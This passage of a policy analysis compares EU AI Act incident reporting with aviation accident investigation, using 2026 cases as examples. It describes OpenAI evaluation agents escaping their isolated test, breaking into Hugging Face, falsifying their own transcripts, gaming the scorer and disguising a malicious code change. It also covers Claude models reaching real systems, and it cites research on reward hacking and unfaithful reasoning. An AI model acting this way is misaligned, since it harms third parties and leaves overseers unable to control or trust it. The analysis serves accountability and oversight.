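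Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model after an incident, either itself or through independent experts, but does not require it to. By contrast, aviation authorities must investigate fatal airliner crashes. An evaluation under Article 92 would also look mainly at the model, while the cause may be a manager's decision.

GovAI recommends seven changes:

1. Companies should have to report near misses.
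2. Reporting should cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should lead to independent investigations.
4. Rules should require more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions.
5. Regulators should specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should pilot safe harbours, which are limited protections from legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports.
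7. Developers should have to plan how to fix failures, and someone should check that they do so and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Aviation already does much of this. Its occurrence reports include near misses, its investigators have a right to evidence, and its "just culture" principle resembles a safe harbour. Tracing an incident to a particular AI agent is a newer problem, since air accident investigators seldom have to work out which aircraft was involved.

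The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also recommended investigating the root causes of major AI incidents so that other sectors could learn from them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a mandatory incident regime for frontier AI, which it treats as a "security-critical" sector alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and life-science research that others could misuse. That classification is a good reason to take AI incidents seriously, but it does not by itself show that aviation's way of investigating would work for AI.

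Independent investigation's contribution to aviation's safety record is hard to measure, because engines, training and air traffic control have improved over the same decades. States also do not always follow the rules. Seven aviation bodies, including associations of airlines, pilots and manufacturers, complain in IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* that states do not always finish or publish their investigations. Only 48% of accidents since 2018 had a published final report, according to a figure from the airline association IATA in CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*.

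According to ICAO, states have sometimes terminated investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations. In March 2026, ICAO approved an amendment to Annex 13 on conflicts of interest that will apply from November 2028. A state with such a conflict will be able, among other options, to delegate the investigation to another state or invite observers. The amendment also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

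### Could it work for AI?

Few people are trained to investigate AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes the investigation and analysis of these incidents as still immature, and many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies an investigator would examine. But in aviation, the EU requires only that each investigation authority have at least one available investigator who can lead the inquiry into a major accident, and countries can share staff or delegate a case. An AI investigator could get help from a company's engineers, as aviation investigators do, provided that the engineers did not decide the conclusions.

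Companies will also object that an investigator would see their trade secrets. Aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too, and EU air accident investigators can see relevant records despite any duty of confidentiality. The investigators are bound by professional secrecy, and protected information appears in the report only if it is relevant to the analysis. A problem specific to AI is that a precise description of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it. An investigator could publish the cause and leave out the method. That would be enough in many cases, though other developers might sometimes need the method to fix the same weakness.

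The number of incidents is a bigger difficulty. In 2025 there were 1.32 accidents per million flights, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*. If a chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day caused serious harm at the same rate per conversation, there would be 132 incidents a day, too many to send a team to each one.

Aviation has too many occurrences for independent investigators to examine them all, so it leaves most of them to the companies. GovAI's proposal is also limited to sufficiently serious incidents, but someone still has to set the threshold. A threshold based only on harm would repeat the Code's mistake of assuming there is more to learn from more severe incidents. An investigator could instead open one inquiry into a group of similar incidents, as aviation authorities can base recommendations on a series of investigations.

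AI also has no standard equivalent of the flight recorder, which could make the causes of incidents harder to find. In the Air France investigation, the BEA learned early on from the aircraft's automatic messages that the speed readings had become inconsistent, but it could not establish why the aircraft fell until search teams recovered the recorders from the seabed in May 2011.

In some ways an AI investigator would have better evidence than a crash investigator. The provider may have a full log of the conversation and can replay it, while nobody can repeat a crash with the same crew. But the provider decides what to log and need not keep a working copy of the model. Flight recorders are useful partly because regulators specify what they must record. GovAI's proposals on preserving data and attributing agents' actions would bring AI closer to this, and would help the provider's own inquiry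 even without an independent investigator.

### Learning and enforcement

Investigators want companies to disclose their mistakes, but a company that expects a fine has a reason to disclose as little as it can. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined this conflict in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system would deter reports if they went to a regulator that can fine the company.

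One suggested solution is to build more than one reporting system. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A separate channel for citizens to report harm could lead to audits and penalties.

The AI Office combines these roles, since it receives reports from companies that the Commission can fine. A separate investigation body would ease the conflict, although the company would still have to report to the AI Office. Safe harbours are another option. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

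A safe harbour is harder to justify for an AI company than for a mechanic, who could lose a job over a single mistake. A large company can afford lawyers and may have profited from the shortcut that caused the harm. If the protection were too broad, a company could escape a deserved penalty by reporting early.

A narrower version of the protection, based on aviation's rule for unintentional breaches, could cover only what the AI Office learned solely from the company's report. If the Office discovered the same failure through a complaint or its own request for documents, it could still impose a fine. A company would then gain by reporting a failure before anyone else did, rather than waiting to see whether it came to light.

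## Can a provider establish why its model acted as it did?

Causes can be reported only if someone can find them. The Code leaves that to the provider. It has no coded declarations like those on the device form and no independent investigators like those in aviation. The Code's approach may be enough if providers can reliably explain their models' behaviour.

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how far providers can establish why their models acted as they did. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies published accounts of what happened, though the Code does not require them to. They could show how their models got out of a test and what the models did next, but they had much weaker evidence for why the models kept going.

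### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task requires a model to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and prove its success by retrieving a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models could be, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally block such work. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access, but the agents shared one service, an internal store of software packages.

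The trouble started in training, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In May, agents whose tasks depended on missing files left notes for other agents in the package store. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

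On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. Two days later, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its live platform and download private data and source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

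Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

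### The evidence behind each account

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from records of its own systems but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. He could infer this from the agent's actions, but the company's records did not include the agent's task.

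OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their actions, their written reasoning and its own monitoring alerts. It also had the models' training records, and it says it reviewed millions of past training and test runs.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They received over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

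They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

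The investigators got better evidence because they checked whether the transcripts they had were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the writer of only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a second set of about 1,200, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An honest root cause analysis based on the first set could have missed this. OpenAI could have run the same check itself, but a Signatory has no duty to test whether its evidence is complete.

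The investigation still fell well short of an aviation inquiry. Wijk and colleagues agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period as 26 June to 13 July and so left out the first warning signs in May. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI investigated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

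A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, along with editorial independence.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent under investigation had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them on purpose, but they cannot rule it out.

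### The causes that OpenAI reported

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model has produced a correct answer, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. OpenAI had set the budgets itself, which makes it more plausible that the extra effort was a cause.

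These findings identify the conditions under which agents looked for another way to pass, but they do not explain why an agent with an impossible task would break into another company instead of reporting that the task was impossible. OpenAI looks to training for an explanation. It found that some training tasks had rewarded models for cheating, and that an official collaboration tool had taught models to cooperate through unofficial channels as well.

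Messages from other agents probably explain the scale of the attack better than they explain the agents' willingness to act without authorization. On 13 May, an agent in training that could not find a file used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. The first note on the board was then a day old, and OpenAI does not report that the agent had read it.

### Where the accounts differ

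The two investigations found different reasons for the attack in the agents' written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed solutions. But they had read the benchmark's paper and assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about this check.

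The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main reason for around 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two reasons overlap, since an earlier attempt can contain both a solution and clues about scoring. One published account also changed on this question. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an edit replaced strong wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections.

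The disagreement affects which remedy would work. Keeping the solutions out of reach would have removed the reason for the attack if the agents were trying to get solutions, but would have done little if they were trying to get past the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents assumed was running, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. If the agents had known this, they might never have attacked Hugging Face, but they would have cheated successfully and OpenAI would have overestimated their abilities. Their mistaken assumption was a cause of the break-in but not of the cheating, and it is not among the three events in OpenAI's "confluence".

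The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The outside investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use other records, but the investigators guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones they had. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, though the investigators cannot rule out subtler ones.

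The figures for impossible tasks do not match either. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve as intended. But OpenAI counts only 198 tasks that no model has solved. Either the creators' estimate is too high or models got some of the correct answers by cheating.

Both accounts leave some questions open. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, so it is unclear how much further the agents would have gone before Hugging Face shut them out.

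The other open question is why people at OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes in its summary of OpenAI's report. OpenAI explains that the significance of the message board "[was] not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. It does not explain why the team that had seen the board in May did not make its significance clear to them, and it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

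### The Code's points for the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's report to the AI Office is confidential, so the table uses only public documents to fill in the Code's points on the chain of events, the model, the available material and the root cause analysis, as if the break-in were reportable.

| Point in the Code | What the public documents contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Chain of events | May: agents in training leave notes in the package store and reach the internet. 26 June: agents take control of the store. 5–7 July: OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes tests. 8 July: agents reach the internet again and set up a new board. 10 July: one finds exposed credentials. 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face. | Why many agents stopped on 12 July |
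| 4. Model involved | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%), both with reduced safeguards | The research model's name and version; details of its training and use that OpenAI withheld |
| 5. Available material | Message board, transcripts with reasoning, monitoring alerts, training records, Hugging Face's records | Exact times for most agent actions; activity lost when an agent's environment reset |
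| 8. Outputs | Descriptions of the agents' messages, commands and files, with short excerpts | The full transcripts |
| 8. Inputs | Instructions to use only the specified weakness; impossible tasks; messages from other agents | Whether agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the messages |
| 8. Failures of mitigations | Agents got around the isolation and network controls; staff did not stop the run after the June alert | Why staff did not act on the signs in May and June |
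| 8. Other factors | Large reasoning budgets; training that rewarded cheating and unofficial cooperation | How much each factor contributed; a test of the training explanation |

A regulator could use this table to follow the break-in almost day by day and would know which logs to request. The gaps are mostly in point 8, and the one about staff is the easiest to fill, because the people who made the decisions can explain them.

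The chain of events also depends on what OpenAI chose to include. It treats the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face, although some of those attacks began on 9 July, while the agents were already using the same message board and some of the same outside accounts. OpenAI may be right that these attacks did not contribute to the break-in. But including them would show the AI Office that Hugging Face was one of several targets, which makes an explanation specific to Hugging Face less convincing.

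### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's post, as quoted by Willison (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained access to real systems.

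Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic blamed misconfigured third-party environments for the access. The models' instructions support this explanation. Each model was told to break into a target to capture a flag, and its instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. Similarly, a security tester who attacks a wrong address supplied by the client has made no error of judgement. The misconfiguration also passes the ordinary test of causation, because the models could not have reached the three organisations without internet access.

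Anthropic has a better defence than OpenAI, because its models' instructions made a real target look like a simulated one, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task.

But the defence only holds until a model has evidence that the target is real. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, each behaved differently once such evidence emerged. A misconfigured network can explain why all three reached a real system, but it does not explain well why they then behaved differently.

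Those differences do not prove that one model was better aligned than another, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. There were only six runs, and the evidence that the target was real may have been stronger in some than in others. Anthropic could test this by running each model many times in the same simulated environment, with the same signs that the target was real, and counting how often it stopped.

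A provider cannot settle the question from the number of runs reviewed either. The whole sequence occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may never have come across a real system. To judge the models, one would need to know how many reached a real system and how many of those stopped.

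In August, the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access in the first three incidents to misconfiguration, and says the company is analysing both cases in depth.

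The set-up therefore explains how the models reached the three organisations. It does not fully explain what they did afterwards, which Anthropic had not finished investigating a month after its disclosure. A Signatory in this position could include the misconfiguration in its initial report. If it then closed the incident, its root cause analysis would cover only the fault that was easiest to find.

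### Outputs that vary between runs

A provider can test a suspected cause by replaying the logged input, as in the limescale case, but a model's outputs can vary even when the input does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with its randomness setting at zero and received 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changed the arithmetic. After they rewrote part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

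A provider could adopt such software before an incident happens. The provider could then reproduce an output exactly, but would still have to change one condition at a time to learn what caused it.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to investigate. If a model does something once in 23,500 runs, a provider needs about 70,000 runs under the same conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Showing that a change in the instructions makes the behaviour rarer would take far more. The provider can save effort by starting the replay just before the critical moment, for example when the model first has a sign that its target is real.

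A faithful replay of the Hugging Face incident is probably impossible, because OpenAI would have to restart hundreds of agents that responded to one another, using a package store it has since removed from that environment. Outsiders such as Wijk and colleagues could not try even a small replay, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. The precaution was sensible for a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented the most direct test of why the model did so.

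In a related experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This is evidence that the bare test set-up was a contributing factor. However, OpenAI does not name the tested model in that passage, and a reader needs to know whether it was the one that led the attack.

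Comparisons across many agents are more reliable than explanations of any one agent's behavior. OpenAI can say with some confidence that impossible tasks and large budgets made agents more likely to join the board, but it could not be as confident about why one particular agent found the Hugging Face credentials and published them.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Both investigations relied on the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked, which can leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are well over a year old, and newer ones may mention such influences more or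 less often.

The result suggests trusting what the reasoning contains more than what it omits. When hundreds of agents write that they want to trick the scorer and then spend days trying to, the text and the actions support each other. The investigators also found that agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans, but this finding is weaker because it rests on something missing from the text. They looked for signs of hiding in the agents' actions as well and found only a few cases, such as the harmless description on the malicious code change.

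How a provider trains its model also affects how reliable the model's written reasoning is as evidence. If the provider penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which makes its transcripts more useful as evidence. The Code does not require a Signatory to say whether it does this, although a reader of point 8 would need to know before accepting quotations from a model's reasoning.

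The results also depend on who reads the text and what they count. The investigators had an AI model search all the transcripts for an interest in tampering with records, and it found a clear interest in at least 20% of agents. Some earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer, and gave around 50%. A root cause analysis could present either figure as fact, so a provider should include its definition of what was counted and a sample that people have checked.

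### Tracing a cause back to training

The explanation that would matter most for the next model is also the hardest to establish. OpenAI examined the main model's training and found tasks that had rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post with an interface that did not allow this. It gave itself full control of its environment and changed the time.

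OpenAI also tracked the behaviour during training. In one of the runs that contributed to the main model, agents probed beyond the limits of their environment more and more often. The rate of unofficial communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This is what one would expect if rewards had taught the model to behave this way, but it could have another explanation. OpenAI reports that the research model trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. The model may have learned to use them mainly because they were there. In that case, the root cause would be a security failure in the training environment, and a better reward system would fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's figures come from a training process that included both the rewards and the access, so they cannot be used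 to separate the effects of the two.

A provider could establish why its model acted as it did by running a controlled experiment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that the company knew the models could cheat on. Once the models learned to cheat, they also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained them to do. When the researchers trained models with instructions that made cheating acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other bad behaviour became much rarer. Because the researchers changed only the instructions, they could attribute the drop to that change.

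OpenAI would have to do something similar, training one model without the flawed rewards and another without the open message board. Fully training a leading model twice more to explain one incident would be extremely expensive. Smaller models would cost less, but they might not develop the same behaviour.

Before it began work at OpenAI, METR proposed that a root cause analysis should ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation that followed took six days on site and did not cover training, so no outsider has published a check of OpenAI's explanation.

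The device form's question "Is root cause confirmed?" would be useful here. OpenAI could answer yes for the route its agents took out of the test environment, and could probably say that impossible tasks were a contributing factor. It would currently have to answer no for the role of training.

An independent investigator with aviation-style powers could read the training records and interview the staff who had dismissed the warnings. That would fill several gaps in the table and test OpenAI's choice of evidence. But the investigator would have the same difficulty with training as OpenAI does, because they would still need the experiment even with access to the records.

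## Which incidents must be reported at all?

A provider has to look for a root cause and explain it to the AI Office only if the event was a serious incident. If OpenAI had decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not one, it would not have had to give the AI Office a root cause analysis or even a chain of events. Companies, lawyers and politicians disagree about what counts as a serious incident. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents that happen during tests.

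### Cybersecurity breaches

Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights. Every other deadline in the measure is for a harm listed in Article 3(49). Because the Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definition, a Signatory can argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of those harms. The five-day deadline would still have some effect on this reading, because it would halve the time allowed for reporting a cyberattack that killed someone, from ten days to five.

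On the wide reading, a serious breach is reportable in itself. The best argument for this is the drafters' example of stealing a model's weights. Such a theft rarely hurts anyone right away, so it would be an odd example if breaches were reportable only once somebody was hurt.

Suppose a hacker copies the weights of the limescale chatbot's model on 5 March 2027 and the provider notices the same day. In September, someone uses the copy, which has no filters, to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. On the wide reading, the provider must report the theft by 10 March. On the narrow reading, it may have nothing to report until it learns in September that its model was involved in the death, and by then the server logs that would show how the hacker got in may be gone.

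The provider might still have to report in March if the theft counted as serious harm to property. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, which relies on the same definition, takes account of how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. Stolen weights are valuable, and nobody can reliably recall a copy. But Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunction *of an AI system*, and here a human stole the weights. It would be easier to argue that the provider must report if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server.

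By contrast, AI agents clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in, but the damage to property may not have been serious, because the agents copied data and source code that Hugging Face still had afterwards. The break-in could still count as a serious incident if the private data included personal data, because it may then have led to an infringement of rules that protect a fundamental right. Article 3(49) does not specify who must have broken those rules.

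### Models in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, agree that the rules do not apply to testing and complain that this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

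The better argument against applying the exemption is that the break-in was not testing at all, because it happened outside the test, at a real company. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did reach the real internet. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, whereas OpenAI had meant to run a closed test.

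The texts on serious incidents support a wider duty. Recital 115 mentions the development of a model as well as its use. Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web copy). In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the Commission counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and treats whatever the provider later develops from that run as the same model. The duty could therefore cover an internal version of a model already on sale, but a new model that the company had never sold would be harder to include.

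These texts have less legal force than the exemption, because a recital creates no duties and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. They matter more for companies that signed the Code. OpenAI has committed to report incidents across the whole lifecycle, whereas Meta, which did not sign, could rely on the exemption after an identical incident.

Article 3(49) also refers to an AI system, whereas the reporting duty falls on providers of models. This difference is a weak reason to exclude incidents involving agents. OpenAI's agents combined a model with software that let it run commands, so they were more than models, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not require the system to be on the market.

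### What companies reported in 2026

After OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents, an official said at the end of July that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express. A briefing is not necessarily a serious incident report under Article 55. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It is not public whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

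It is less clear whether OpenAI reported what its agents did on DseWiki. The agents made 14,666 edits across 4,584 pages, and some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color. Its 7 September story treats the report that Regnier confirmed receiving as being about the wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) made the same connection a day later. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

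All three accounts may go back to the same remarks. ABC Color quotes Regnier confirming an incident report from OpenAI, but the quote does not name the incident. Hennis quotes him saying incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Euractiv links to its own article on that warning to support its statement that OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

Euractiv's version is more likely to be right, because it explicitly distinguishes the two incidents. The timing also fits. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so under the Code its initial report was due by 25 July and its first intermediate report by 22 August. By 7 September, the Commission should have had at least two reports from OpenAI about Hugging Face, and Regnier may have been referring to one of them. However, Euractiv does not attribute its statement about the wiki to the Commission, and OpenAI may have described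 the wiki in a report on Hugging Face, as a pattern connected with the break-in.

The third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages for the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received a formal incident report.

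The disagreement about what happened at RubyGems affects whether OpenAI had to report it. If the agents only downloaded public packages, there was no incident. If they tried to break in and failed, it was a near miss. If they succeeded, it was a cybersecurity breach, which is reportable on the wide reading. The kind of investigation the Code requires could settle this, but the duty to investigate depends on the answer. The Code's "reasonable likelihood" test helps a provider that is unsure whether its model was involved in a breach, but not one that doubts there was a breach.

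Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may interpret its duty fairly narrowly, since the one it reported seems to be the most serious. This is plausible, but a company that took the wide reading might have done the same. It would have reported the Hugging Face incident as a cyberattack, and it could have left out the RubyGems incident because it found no evidence of an attack. The wiki case is weak evidence of OpenAI's interpretation, because it may not meet the threshold on either reading.

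### The cases on each reading

Hennis compares the wiki with each harm in the definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. He considers a dormant wiki full of agents' messages to be far from serious harm to property. His argument is persuasive, although the case for calling this a serious incident would have been stronger if any of the agents' attempts to exploit the site had succeeded.

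The scale of the activity does not clearly change the result. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes a single failure. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. On DseWiki, each agent made fewer than five edits on average, and no single edit did serious harm. A regulator would have to look at all 3,103 agents together to see what was wrong. The Code lets a Signatory combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is itself a serious incident.

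The table applies both readings to the four cases. The narrow reading covers only the harms listed in the Act and excludes testing before release. The wide reading adds serious cybersecurity breaches and covers the whole lifecycle.

| Case | Narrow reading | Wide reading | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Doubtful | Reportable within five days | OpenAI reported it |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Doubtful | Probably reportable | Anthropic briefed the Commission |
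| DseWiki | Not reportable | Reportable only if agents breached the site's security | OpenAI probably did not report it |
| RubyGems | Not reportable | Reportable only if agents broke in | OpenAI filed no formal report |

Bastians and Herbosch take a view between these readings, that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. Both parts of this view can be true because the Act's coverage may depend on details that have little to do with how dangerous an incident was. Two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the break-in involved a model to which the duty clearly applied. If the research model had acted alone, the exemption for testing would have been a stronger defence, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack.

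### Events below the threshold

On most readings, the wiki case was no more than a near miss. The Code does not require a separate report for near misses, but Hennis points out that Signatories use information about them when identifying systemic risks (Measure 2.1). Near misses can also oblige Signatories to reassess their Framework (Measure 1.3) or update their Model Report (Measure 7.6). The AI Office receives updated Model Reports, so it might learn of a near miss that way. But a Model Report justifies the level of risk and need not explain why agents took over a wiki.

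Raising the reporting threshold would save work. The AI Office employs around 125 people, which Benifei told AFP was nowhere near enough. If providers had to report every unauthorised action by an agent, a single wiki could lead to thousands of reports. Companies also need to know in advance what the duty covers, because the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover under Article 101.

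The summer's incidents are still a strong argument for reporting near misses. Agents stopped using DseWiki on 2 July, six days before other agents set up the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry into why agents were communicating through someone else's website might have identified a cause of the later attack before anyone was harmed. OpenAI may not have known about the wiki in time. Hennis notes that the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 include watching public forums, which could have revealed it.

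In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had acted unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, according to Euractiv. But the company sets the framework's scope and can change it.

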